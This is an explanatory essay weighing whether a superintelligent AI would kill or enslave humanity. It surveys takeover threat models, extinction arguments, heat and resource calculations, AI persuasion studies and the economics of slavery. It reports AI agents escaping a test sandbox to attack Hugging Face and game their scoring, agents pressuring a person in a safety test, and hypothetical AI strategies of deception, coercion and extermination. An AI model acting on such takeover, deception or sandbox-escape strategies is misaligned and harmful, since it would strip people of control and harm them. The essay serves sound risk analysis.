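# Whether a superintelligent AI would kill people or enslave them

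## The outcomes being compared

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking, including planning, science and persuasion. No such system exists today. If one took power against our wishes, it might kill everyone, keep people alive and force them to work, or leave them alive, perhaps even comfortable, but with no say over anything important.

Many writers on the subject think a superintelligent AI would be more likely to kill people than enslave them, because it would have to kill humanity only once but would have to rule it forever and guard against revolt. They also argue that death is permanent, whereas people under a tyrant may one day get free. This reasoning mixes claims about what an AI would want, how much effort each outcome would take, and how bad each would be, and nobody can test these claims without first defining the terms.

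### Why an AI might take over at all

An AI is misaligned when its goals conflict with what its developers, or people in general, want. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes two ways this could happen. Developers might specify the wrong objective, and the system might pursue it even if it understood what they meant. Training might also go wrong in a way that is harder to see, because reinforcement learning, a central method for training AI systems, rewards behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour. A system that behaved well throughout training could still have been pursuing a different goal.

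Much of the debate concerns an indifferent AI, one to which human survival matters only if it affects the AI's goals. An AI takeover happens when AI systems take effectively all power from humans without their agreement.

An AI built to do chemistry or run a shipping company might still try to take over. The usual explanation is that almost any large task goes better with more computers, electricity, money and freedom to act. If one AI aims to prove theorems, another to make steel and a third to cure a disease, each would get further with more data centres and factories, and none could continue once it was switched off. So each has a reason to gather resources and resist shutdown, though it values neither for its own sake. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro published an early version of the argument in 2008. Sienicki and Sienicki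 (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept it only conditionally, because they think whether a system comes to seek power depends on the system and the constraints around it. An AI that handles one short request at a time, or whose goals include staying within the limits people set, may never have a reason to gather more resources.

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from an isolated cybersecurity test and attacked the company Hugging Face. Investigators found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test scored them and to outwit it, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The agents took access nobody had given them because it helped with their task. This is decent evidence that AI systems will take useful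 access, but much weaker evidence that they would try to hold power over people.

Some philosophers have suggested that a superintelligence might pursue the values people would hold if they were impartial and ideally rational. This would require moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent mind would reach and feel moved to act on. Rendall and colleagues note that philosophers dispute whether intelligent minds would converge in this way, and that even an AI which recognised moral truths might not act on them. A skilled fraudster, for example, understands what his victims feel and cheats them anyway. Intelligence alone is therefore a poor guarantee that a superintelligence would be kind. This doesn't show that it would be cruel, and developers may succeed in training one to care about people.

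### What could happen to people

Extinction is the death of every human. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that superintelligence would cause it. Soares told Scripps News, for *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, that he is talking about "literally everyone on the planet dying".

Mass death with survivors is a different outcome from extinction. If 99% of today's 8.3 billion people died, about 83 million would remain, roughly the population of Germany, and they might rebuild. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that humans live far apart and in very different circumstances, so anyone who argues that humans would go extinct has to explain why no group would survive and adapt. They also distinguish extinction from an irreversible collapse of civilisation, in which people survive but lose the ability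 to restore a viable future.

Enslavement means keeping people alive under coercion because the AI wants their work or services. An AI that enslaved people would have to keep them fit enough to work, and would lose its reason to keep them if something else could do the work with fewer resources. An AI could also hold people captive without wanting any work from them, for example to study them or use them as hostages. This might feel much like enslavement to the captives, but the AI's reason for keeping them would not depend on the value of their work.

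Disempowerment is the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future, whether or not the AI kills anyone or makes anyone work. A permanently enslaved or captive population is disempowered, and so is one that lives comfortably under an AI it cannot remove or overrule. Disempowerment can also happen gradually, without a seizure of power. Sienicki and Sienicki describe institutions delegating more and more decisions to AI until people have no realistic way to take them back.

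In "AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment" (2025), the philosopher Adam Bales asks what it means for AI systems to gain power and for humans to lose it, and which factual claims must hold for the gain to cause the loss. AI systems could gain power without humans losing it. For example, an AI that diagnoses illness better than any doctor may give patients more control over their lives. People lose power when AI systems can decide matters that people want to decide themselves, and do so against people's choices. Rendall and colleagues cite Bales when they say it remains uncertain whether a superintelligence's goals would conflict with human ones in this way.

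The physicist Max Tegmark drew up the best-known catalogue of possible endings in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, lists twelve of them. In three, nobody ever builds a superintelligence: a human surveillance state bans the research ("1984"), society gives up modern technology ("reversion"), or humanity destroys itself first by other means ("self-destruction"). In two utopias, people live peacefully alongside cyborgs and uploaded minds, under a system of property rights or after abolishing property. The remaining seven turn on who is in charge once a superintelligence exists:

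| Tegmark's scenario | What happens to people |
|---|---|
| Conquerors | The AI decides that humans are a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources and gets rid of them by a method they do not even understand |
| Descendants | AIs replace humans but give them a graceful exit, so that people see the AIs as worthy heirs |
| Zookeeper | An all-powerful AI keeps some humans, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate |
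| Benevolent dictator | Everybody knows that the AI runs society under strict rules, and most people approve |
| Protector god | The AI promotes human happiness, and hides so well that many people doubt it exists |
| Gatekeeper | The AI interferes only as far as it must to stop anyone building another superintelligence |
| Enslaved god | Humans confine the AI and use it to produce wealth and technology |

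Humans go extinct in both the conquerors and descendants scenarios, but only the conquerors scenario involves an attack. In the zookeeper scenario, the AI keeps humans captive but doesn't make them work, and under the benevolent dictator they live comfortably but without power. SuperSummary, a publisher of study guides, sorts the catalogue into peaceful coexistence, extinction and the prevention of superintelligence, but the zookeeper scenario fits none of those groups well. No scenario involves forced human labour, and in the only one with slavery in its name, humans enslave an AI.

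### The pictures from fiction

Popular ideas about the subject come more from plays and films than from Tegmark. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, forced labour. Čapek's robots are artificial workers who revolt and kill every human except a builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do. They then discover that nobody is left who knows how to make more robots. In *The Terminator* (1984), a military computer network decides that all people are a threat and starts a nuclear war, and the survivors fight its machines for decades. The machines mostly kill people, but they keep some prisoners alive as slaves to load corpses. In *The Matrix* (1999), machines hold people in pods, draw energy from their bodies and occupy their minds with a simulated world. Viewers often call this enslavement, although the people in the pods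 do no work.

In researchers' scenarios, the AI usually has no malice toward people. Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, once wrote that the more probable danger is an AI that "simply doesn't care about us much either way" and wipes people out while pursuing another goal. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes both him and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who observed that human bodies are made of useful atoms. Stephen Hawking compared humanity to ants living where an engineer with nothing against ants plans to build a hydroelectric dam.

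The long war seen in films is usually dropped too. A film needs a resistance that might win, but an AI that could plan far better than its opponents would have little reason to start a fight until it expected to finish it quickly. Rendall and colleagues compare human speculation about a superintelligence's military methods to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. They also allow for a case in which an AI that is not yet dominant fears shutdown, its developers fear the AI, and each side has an incentive to strike first.

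### What the risk figures count

Published estimates of the danger often combine several of these outcomes in one number. The most quoted come from a survey of AI researchers that Katja Grace led for the research group AI Impacts in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, as she recounts in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Its main question on the subject is what probability respondents put on future AI advances causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of ...". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) also gives two variants with the same combined outcome, one specifying human inability to control advanced AI as the cause and the other adding a limit of 100 years.

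*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered the main question in 2023, with a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. AI Impacts ran the newest round of the survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median had doubled to 10%, while the mean had risen only to 18.3%. Across all three variants of the question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

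Those numbers don't measure how likely researchers think extinction is, because someone who answers 10% may have in mind extinction, enslavement or a comfortable but permanent captivity. There are also reasons to doubt the numbers themselves. Only about a tenth of the invited researchers replied, and the researchers who ran the survey think it probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the conferences from which it drew its sample. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the complaint that such wording itself promotes the idea of an existential threat. Individual answers in the 2023 round ranged from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), so the median reflects very little agreement.

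Journalists also conflate the outcomes. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, but his warning was of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", not extinction. People could lose control permanently and all survive.

Some estimates count only deaths. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at over 10%, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)* lists much lower extinction forecasts from an older tournament, in which AI experts competed with superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel surveyed in May and June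 2026 estimated the chance that, by 2100, an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert estimate was 10% if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid and 2% if it is slow.

| Estimate | Figure | Would 99% dead count? | Would permanent disempowerment with nobody dead count? | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Median 10%, no date | Only if the survivors were permanently and severely disempowered | Yes, if severe enough | Portfolio |
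| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | Median 10% by 2100 | Yes, if the deaths fell within five years | No | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | Over 10% within a decade | No | No | Los Angeles Times |
| AI experts, older tournament | 3% by 2100 | No | No | Globaia |
| Superforecasters, same tournament | 0.38% by 2100 | No | No | Globaia |

Three of these estimates are at or just above 10%, but they measure different things. A forecaster who wants to compare killing with enslavement has to split the outcomes, as the researcher Ryan Greenblatt does when he separately estimates how many people a takeover would kill.

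### Likelier, easier, worse

Arguments about what a superintelligence would do to people also conflate three questions that need separate answers: which outcome is more likely, which is easier to bring about, and which is worse.

How easily an AI could bring about an outcome affects the outcome's likelihood only in combination with motive. A dairy farmer could slaughter his herd in far less time than he spends milking it over the years, but he keeps milking because he wants the milk. The chance of an outcome is the chance that the AI could bring it about, multiplied by the chance that it would choose to if it could. The first factor might decide the matter for a weak AI, but if an AI could easily either kill or rule people, the outcome depends almost entirely on the second factor, and the relative difficulty of the two options is only one consideration in its choice.

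Whether extinction or enslavement would be worse is a question about values, and the worse outcome may be the less likely one. If enslavement were a tenth as likely as extinction but ten times as bad, the two would have equal expected harm (probability multiplied by severity). Which is worse depends partly on lock-in, the possibility that people become unable to change the conditions they live under.

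The short argument for extermination is that killing people happens once while ruling them goes on for ever, and that the dead cannot recover. The first point is about which outcome is easier to bring about, and the second is about which is worse. Neither shows that killing is more likely without a further premise about what the AI would want from living people.

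## The case that it would kill people

The best-known argument that a superintelligence would kill everyone starts from the claim that it would want nothing from living people. Nate Soares set it out in a blog post, *But why would the AI kill us?*, and he and Eliezer Yudkowsky made the case at book length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). It has four premises:

1. The AI is indifferent to human survival.
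2. People, other living things and the places they live contain matter and energy that the AI could use.
3. The AI can take these as well as the Sun and the asteroids, so the abundance of space doesn't protect Earth.
4. People who built one superintelligence could build a second, which might get in the way of the first.

Soares concludes that such an AI would destroy all sentient life that began on Earth. He thinks its need for resources would be reason enough, and that the danger of a rival would be another reason.

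### An AI that doesn't care either way

Suppose an AI is deciding whether to clear a city to make room for a data centre. Call *G* what it gains from the land and materials, *C* what the clearing costs it, and *V* the value it places on the survival of the people who live there. It clears the city if

*G* > *C* + *V*

Most people would make *V* enormous. For an indifferent AI, *V* includes only how useful the residents are for its other goals. Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to be about as useful to it as horses were after the car, a comparison that a Bucknell University course page (2026) summarises. One commenter on Soares's post objected that he had left out some uses, such as studying people or trading with them. But if *V* really is zero, any gain larger than the resources needed to get it is enough. Soares makes the same point about energy. An indifferent AI would have reason to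 use the biosphere (all the living things on Earth) if it held more energy than it would take to collect, even if the Sun holds more.

Indifference would protect people only if the AI had no use for the place where they live. Hawking's comparison with ants illustrates this, as does the comparison with crabgrass on a construction site in *The Problem*, by Soares's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Truong, Puranam and Koçak's *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments made on the Lex Fridman Podcast, identifies three guests who thought advanced AIs might lose interest in people, or stay curious about them, and so leave them unharmed.

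Soares wrote the post for people who wonder why an AI with no interest in them wouldn't just leave them alone. That a superintelligence would be indifferent is a separate claim, and he added a note at the top of the post to clarify this after commenters pressed him on it. A reader can accept every step about resources and rivals and still think extinction unlikely if she expects a superintelligence to care about people at least slightly.

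He himself thinks that making an AI care even slightly, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, would be almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem (getting an AI to have the goals its developers intend). MIRI supports this with a comparison to evolution. Natural selection gave people a taste for sugar and fat, which led them to nourishing food until they invented junk food. MIRI expects training to leave AIs with similar stand-ins for what their developers wanted, and expects that pursuing these will no longer achieve the original aim once an AI is powerful enough to reshape the world.

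The resulting goals could be complex. On the book's website, in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, Soares tells a parable about an AI that burns every human for fuel and then fills galaxies with elaborate puppet shows, in which no two puppets speak the same words and which nobody is alive to watch. The parable is a fair reply to the view that only a crude, single-minded machine would be dangerous. But the comparison with evolution supports strange goals better than it supports complete indifference, because natural selection also left humans fond of other species, such as whales and dogs.

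The title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also leaves out a condition. As Steven Adler notes in his review, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares mean a superintelligence built with methods similar to today's. They think people could solve alignment with enough trial and error, as the pioneers of flight learned by jumping off hilltops, but they don't expect a second try if the first superintelligence goes wrong. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments step in soon and forcefully. That figure depends as much on their confidence in the first premise as on any claim about resources.

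### Why the rest of the universe wouldn't protect Earth

Space contains vastly more matter and energy than Earth, so people often ask why an AI wouldn't mine asteroids instead. Soares answers that it could do both. It could also kill everyone without touching Earth by building a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors around the Sun, which would freeze the planet.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes the AI researcher Connor Leahy and his co-authors, who describe a gradual version. AIs that needed more energy could take over the electricity grid, and if that wasn't enough, they could capture all the Sun's light. If they needed more computing power, they could cover the planet with data centres and level cities for the space and materials.

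The amounts of energy involved are tiny for the AI. Earth catches about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so an AI with a Dyson sphere could keep the planet lit by giving up about a two-billionth of its power. Living things would also provide little fuel. Soares recalls that burning a square metre of biosphere gives about ten times the energy that area receives from a day's sunlight, though he warns that he hasn't redone the calculation for years. If so, burning all life on Earth would yield about as much energy as the planet gets from ten days of sunlight.

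Soares thinks an AI might want even that. The universe is expanding, and distant galaxies are passing permanently out of reach, so an AI that sets out sooner can get to more of them.

Paul Christiano, the safety researcher who warned of an irreversible loss of control, replied under the post that Soares should put numbers on this. He guessed that killing humanity would increase an AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. He thought keeping Earth fit for people might delay the AI by about a month, or by only hours or days on the faster timetable that MIRI expects. Soares replied but didn't dispute these figures. If *V* is exactly zero, the argument still holds, because even a trillionth is a gain. But an AI would need to care only very slightly about people to pass up so small a gain, so the argument depends heavily on complete indifference.

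### Heat from industrial expansion

An AI might make Earth uninhabitable long before it could build anything around the Sun. Christiano thinks it more plausible that people would die as a by-product of the rapid growth of machines, factories and power plants run by AI. MIRI describes machinery that copies itself until its waste products and heat make Earth uninhabitable, perhaps within a few months. MIRI gives no figures for the heat, but it is easy to estimate roughly.

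Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts, roughly the output of 20,000 large power stations. Sunlight arrives at about 1,361 watts per square metre. Earth intercepts a disc of it with a radius of 6,371 kilometres and reflects about 30%, so it absorbs about 120,000 terawatts, or 6,000 times what people use. Thirteen doublings multiply a quantity by 8,192, so if human energy use kept doubling, it would produce as much heat as Earth absorbs from the Sun before the thirteenth doubling was complete.

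A planet settles at the temperature at which it radiates as much heat as it takes in. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, the heat it radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero). If the total heat it must radiate doubles, its temperature rises by a factor of the fourth root of 2, or about 1.19. Earth now radiates to space like a body at about 255 K, or −18°C, which physicists call its effective temperature. Multiplying by 1.19 gives about 303 K, or 30°C, 48 degrees hotter.

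| Doublings of industry | Power in terawatts | Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Effective temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (today) | 20 | 0.02% | 255 K |
| 6 | 1,280 | 1% | 256 K |
| 10 | 20,480 | 17% | 265 K |
| 12 | 81,920 | 68% | 290 K |
| About 12.6 | 120,000 | 100% | 303 K |
| 13 | 163,840 | 137% | 316 K |

Most of the warming comes in the last few doublings. After six doublings, the waste heat would warm the planet about as strongly as all the carbon dioxide people have added to the air. After ten, Earth would be about 10 degrees hotter, and two more doublings would add another 25 degrees.

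The sum leaves out a good deal. The effective temperature isn't the temperature at the ground, where greenhouse gases keep the average near 15°C. If the ground warmed by the same 48 degrees, its average would be about 63°C, and the extra water vapour in the air would probably push it higher. The oceans would soak up much of the heat at first, so the full rise would take years. The source of the power matters too. Solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that would have warmed Earth anyway, so the sum applies to nuclear power, fusion or energy beamed down from space. (An AI that covered the farmland with solar panels would starve people instead.)

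The calculation also doesn't show how fast this would happen. If energy use grew by 2% a year, it would double every 35 years and take about 440 years to match the sunlight Earth absorbs. For that to happen in three months, industry would have to double every week. No factory has come close to copying itself in a week, although bacteria can copy themselves in under an hour.

An AI could let Earth become too hot for people well before the heat impaired its own equipment, because machines can run at temperatures that would kill a person. It would still have some reason to avoid overheating the planet, since computers and engines work less well in hot surroundings, and it might move its heaviest industry into space.

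Heat could also kill people whom an attack would miss, even in the most scattered groups. If the average ground temperature were above 60°C, hardly anyone could survive outside a sealed and cooled shelter.

### Fear of a second superintelligence

The second motive Soares describes is to stop people from building a rival AI. People who had just built one superintelligence would know how to build another, and the next might have different goals. Even if humans could never defeat the first AI, he argues, the rival might. He adds that killing people sounds much easier than monitoring them well enough to stop every attempt.

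A superintelligence might not need to worry about people building a rival. If it were a year ahead of any competitor when it took over, its lead would grow, because people would have to start again with whatever chips it left them while it used the rest to keep improving itself. Christiano estimates that even a moderately advanced AI civilisation could use far less than a trillionth of its resources to bring the chance that humans seriously inconvenience it below one in a billion.

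An AI would have more reason to fear humans if it had only just taken over, or hadn't yet. Christiano thinks weaker systems might kill many people during a takeover, either to carry out threats they had made or because they had no other way to be sure that humans were harmless. But an AI that weak might still need people to run its power stations and repair its machines, which would be a reason to delay killing them.

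Even a well-founded fear of rivals would only give an AI a reason to stop people building other AIs. Building them takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which come from a handful of factories, and a great deal of electricity. An AI that destroyed the factories and data centres would remove most of the danger, at least for many years. It might also kill the engineers or attack whole industrial countries. But fishermen on a remote island couldn't build a superintelligence, so this motive explains mass death far better than extinction.

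### If several AIs held power

Soares assumes that a single AI would be in charge. In his reply to Christiano, he said he didn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks one AI could gain a decisive advantage fairly easily. If he is wrong and several AIs share power, people might be safer. Two of the podcast guests whom Truong and colleagues studied argued that advanced AIs would have different goals and keep one another in check, and that defending systems would be at least as clever as attacking ones.

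Christiano draws nearly the opposite conclusion, that conflict between AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. For example, if two equally powerful AIs each doubled their industry every month, and sparing Earth delayed growth by a month, an AI that spared it alone would end up with half as many factories as its rival, perhaps just before a war. Each would therefore have a reason to ruin the planet, even though neither would fall behind if both spared it, and together they would lose almost nothing by doing so.

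Two superintelligences might foresee this and make an enforceable agreement, as some rival states have done about weapons. But the agreement wouldn't necessarily protect humans, because the AIs would need a reason to include human survival in it. If neither cared whether humans survived, they might agree to divide Earth between them.

### Technology that may be impossible

Some of the argument's most memorable examples involve technology that nobody knows how to build. The AI in Soares's parable pulls the hydrogen out of the Sun to fuse it more efficiently, then leaves for other stars at close to the speed of light. If extracting the hydrogen is impossible, or would take ten thousand years, the Sun's energy gives an AI no reason to kill anyone soon.

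MIRI expects a superintelligent AI to develop extraordinary technology because it would think so fast. It asks readers to imagine, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock and think 10,000 times faster than people, getting through about 200 years of thinking every week. MIRI accepts that experiments and construction would slow them down, just as a car that was a hundred times faster wouldn't make a shopping trip a hundred times shorter. It thinks they would work like the designers of space probes, who plan carefully and run simulations to avoid expensive tests. They might also favour tiny machines or engineered microbes, because small things are quicker to build and test.

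This is a good reason to expect fast progress in mathematics and software, where most of the work is thinking, but a weaker reason to expect it in heavy industry. Two guests in Truong and colleagues' study argued that an AI takeover would need specialised computing infrastructure that takes years to build, which would give society time to respond. Another argued that Earth doesn't have the energy or materials for a runaway AI, and that a system that destroyed its surroundings would destroy itself.

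The claim that Earth lacks the energy looks wrong given the figures above. Industry could use a thousand times more power than it does today and still produce only about a sixth as much heat as the planet absorbs from the Sun. The claim about self-destruction is stronger, but only for an AI that still depends on people and farms. An AI with its own robots, mines and power plants could survive without them.

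Even if an AI never took human bodies apart for their atoms, its factories could kill people by poisoning or overheating the planet. For that, it would need an industry that could run, repair and multiply itself without human help. No such industry exists, and building one might take decades, but it would require no new physics.

### How common the argument is

Truong and colleagues give some idea of how often people reason this way. They used language models to analyse what guests said about AI in the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026, and separate each conclusion from the reasoning behind it. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the resulting chains of reasoning and accepted 196 without reservation.

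The researchers compared 106 pessimistic conclusions about the risk to human existence with the optimistic ones and sorted the pessimists' reasoning into 32 causal stories. The most common story, in which a misaligned superintelligence eliminates humanity, appeared in 14 chains of reasoning from 12 speakers. The next most common were technology that outpaces human control (11 chains) and self-improving AI that escapes control (10). The hostile uprising familiar from films appeared in only four chains.

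The leading category is broader than Soares's argument. It covers AIs that seek resources and self-preservation in pursuit of goals with no place for humans, and the outcome it describes is "extinction or catastrophic harm", so some of the 12 speakers may have had outcomes other than extinction in mind. Guests on one podcast also aren't a representative sample of AI researchers. The general idea was the most common one among the pessimists in this group, but we can't tell from the count how many of them accept all four premises.

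Truong and colleagues also found that about two-thirds of the root disagreements between optimists and pessimists concerned causes or forecasts, and only 11% concerned values. For example, the AI pioneer Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both treated extinction as unacceptable. They disagreed about whether AI would improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and whether people could recover if those measures failed.

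## The case that it would enslave people

An AI could win power before it had its own mines, factories and robots. It would then need a great deal of physical work that only people could do. The argument for extermination assumes that an AI would want nothing from living people, which may be true once it has that infrastructure.

### A ready-made workforce

More than three billion people have jobs, and between them they already know how to run chip factories, repair power lines and drive lorries. They recover from most injuries on their own, grow their own food, and raise and train their replacements. An AI that seized control tomorrow would need people to run the power stations, as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has said. So even an AI that was indifferent to people would have a strong reason to keep them alive.

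In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) expect a superintelligence to eventually act on the physical world through robots. They think it would probably use people or simpler remote-controlled machines, such as drones, until it has those robots. They mention this only in a footnote and don't say whether the people would be willing.

An AI might well take over before it has a robot workforce. Software can spread to thousands of computers in minutes, while building the robots would take much longer. An AI that waited for them would give its developers time to notice its goals and retrain it or switch it off, and a rival AI might seize power first.

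The AI might use force on its workers because they could shut it down by refusing to work. If enough power station staff walked out, the computers it runs on would lose power.

The need for labour does not give an AI a reason to enslave people permanently. One of the first things it would want from its workers is more robots, and every robot would make some of the workers unnecessary. If replacing the workers took several decades, though, many people would live and die in servitude.

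A superintelligent AI would keep people enslaved permanently only if they provided something machines couldn't. Suppose developers rewarded an AI whenever users liked its answers, and the training left it wanting human approval for its own sake. It might keep a population of people to praise it and punish anyone who stopped. But it would have to want praise from real people specifically. If imitations satisfied it, it could build something that needed fewer resources, like the puppets in Soares's parable.

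### Force, dependence and unwitting service

Under open coercion, people know who their master is and what will happen if they refuse. An AI might cut off a mining town's electricity until the miners went back to work, or send armed drones to patrol the mine. It could watch its workers far more closely than past slave owners could, since most adults carry a phone with a microphone and a location tracker. Still, force works better for jobs that are easy to check, such as digging, than for jobs like chip design, where an engineer who hates her master could add a flaw that is hard to detect.

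An AI that controlled the banks, the employers and the food supply could also rule people through wages, and would seldom have to threaten anyone. Employees today can usually leave a bad job for another, but a worker whose only alternative was hunger would be coerced even if she had signed a contract. Controlling the news would also help the AI, because workers couldn't join a strike in the next city if they never heard about it.

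People might also do an AI's work for reasons they believed were their own. Nobody would be threatening them, so this wouldn't strictly be enslavement. They would still be disempowered if they could never stop, even after they understood what they were doing.

### Servants who think it was their idea

In *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, an extract from his 2026 book on AI, the biophysicist Gregory Stock argues that a superintelligence would not need to enslave people because they already serve it. He imagines a fairly dim AI that could put down a revolt but reasons that people have nuclear weapons and might do some damage first. So it decides to deceive them into building power stations, memory and advanced chips, and into digging up rare earth minerals, a job too messy for robots. To be safe, it also gets them to record their conversations and hand over their weapons systems.

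Stock then points out that people already do all of this. Some of the cleverest people neglect their families to make AI more capable, and countries compete to spend the most on it. He asks why an AI would want to get rid of such cheap and devoted servants, especially since he thinks it would rather live in space and would want little from Earth except people and the materials they extract.

He is right about what people are doing, but that doesn't show that they are serving an AI. Companies build data centres because they expect to make money, and governments support them because they fear falling behind other countries. They would do the same for a machine that had no goals, just as British investors put their savings into railways in the 1840s.

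Stock's story does show how an AI with its own goals could benefit from human labour for years without threatening anyone, just by letting people carry on. This would not be servitude as long as people could stop. A company can still cancel a data centre. If an AI could prevent that, the people building the data centre would have lost control of their own work, whatever their reasons for starting.

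In Stock's story, willing service could still end in extinction. He rejects predictions of doom, but he sketches how an AI that tired of people might remove them. It would wait a century while its servants came to depend on it for everything and trained robots to replace them in every job, then switch itself off without warning. He expects that 95% of the population would die within months, after which the AI could restart and hunt down the survivors.

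### How well AI persuades people

Stock's imaginary AI relies on deception, so his story depends partly on how persuasive AI can be. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four preregistered experiments, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. They reported the results in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint from June 2026 that they have since updated.

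In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100. They then discussed it by text with an AI or a human who was trying to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. Conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

The AI systems moved opinion about 13 points further than the control chat did. Every group of humans moved it less than the AI systems, even though the best performers in every group except the randomly chosen people could win prizes of up to £1,000.

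| Human persuaders | Number | How far they moved opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they chose the issues themselves. Forty-three of them returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. Hackenburg and colleagues compared persuaders within each experiment and found that the AI's lead fell from 6.0 points before the coaching to 4.1 after it.

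The AI's lead over the debaters disappeared only when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a debater. Before that, its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The restriction cut the AI's checkable claims from 37 to about 12 per conversation. Participants were bad at recognising false claims, and these were about as closely linked to persuasion as true ones.

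In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

These are large effects for one short conversation, but they faded. When the researchers contacted 2,782 participants from the opinion experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

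An AI that kept people working by persuasion would have to keep talking to them, which would be easy if it already ran their phones. But persuasion might not be enough. Someone deciding whether to spend her life working for an AI would have much more reason to resist than a study participant who softened her view of a policy or gave away a few pence.

A superintelligence would presumably argue better than the models in these experiments, but making more claims might not help it much. Persuasion rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each further gain of the same size required multiplying the number of claims by the same factor, and people can read only so fast.

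AI systems have also tried to influence people without being told to. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in one of its tests in the summer of 2026 pressured a real person to help with their task, and the person refused.

### What conquerors wanted

Throughout history, stronger groups that conquered weaker ones have put them to work, killed them, or driven them out. Their choice depended a good deal on whether they were short of workers.

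In *The Causes of Slavery* (1969), the economist Evsey Domar gave the best-known explanation of forced labour, arguing that it tends to appear where land is plentiful and workers are scarce. The Dutch scholar Herman Nieboer had defended the idea at length in 1900, so economists call it the Nieboer–Domar hypothesis.

Suppose a family can grow 100 sacks of grain a year on land that anyone may farm. A landowner who wants to hire them must offer about 100 sacks, or they will farm for themselves. They would grow about 100 for him too, so he would gain nothing. If the government forbids them to leave, he can give them the 40 sacks they need to live on and keep the other 60. Domar concludes that free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work can't all exist together, although any two of them can.

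He also works out when an owner would gain by freeing his slaves. Let *F* be what a free worker produces and *S* what a slave produces, with *W* the free worker's wage and *U* the slave's upkeep. The owner does better with free workers only if

*F* − *S* > *W* − *U*

Suppose a free worker produces 100 sacks and an unwilling slave produces 80. If the free worker's wage is 100 sacks and the slave's upkeep is 40, replacing the slave with a free worker gains the owner 20 sacks of output but costs him 60 more, so he keeps the slave. Once the population has grown until land is scarce, hungry people will work for 40 sacks. A free worker then costs no more than a slave and still produces more, so the owner no longer has a reason to own people.

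Russia fits Domar's hypothesis well. Its peasants were free before 1550 and serfs a hundred years later. In between, the state was granting land to support large numbers of soldiers, while peasants were leaving for newly conquered country along the Volga. The American South also fits, but England after the Black Death doesn't, because serfdom didn't return even though the plague had left the country short of workers. Domar suggests that the English landowners were too divided to get their way. He accepts that scarce labour isn't enough to produce serfdom and that a government must also be willing to stop people leaving.

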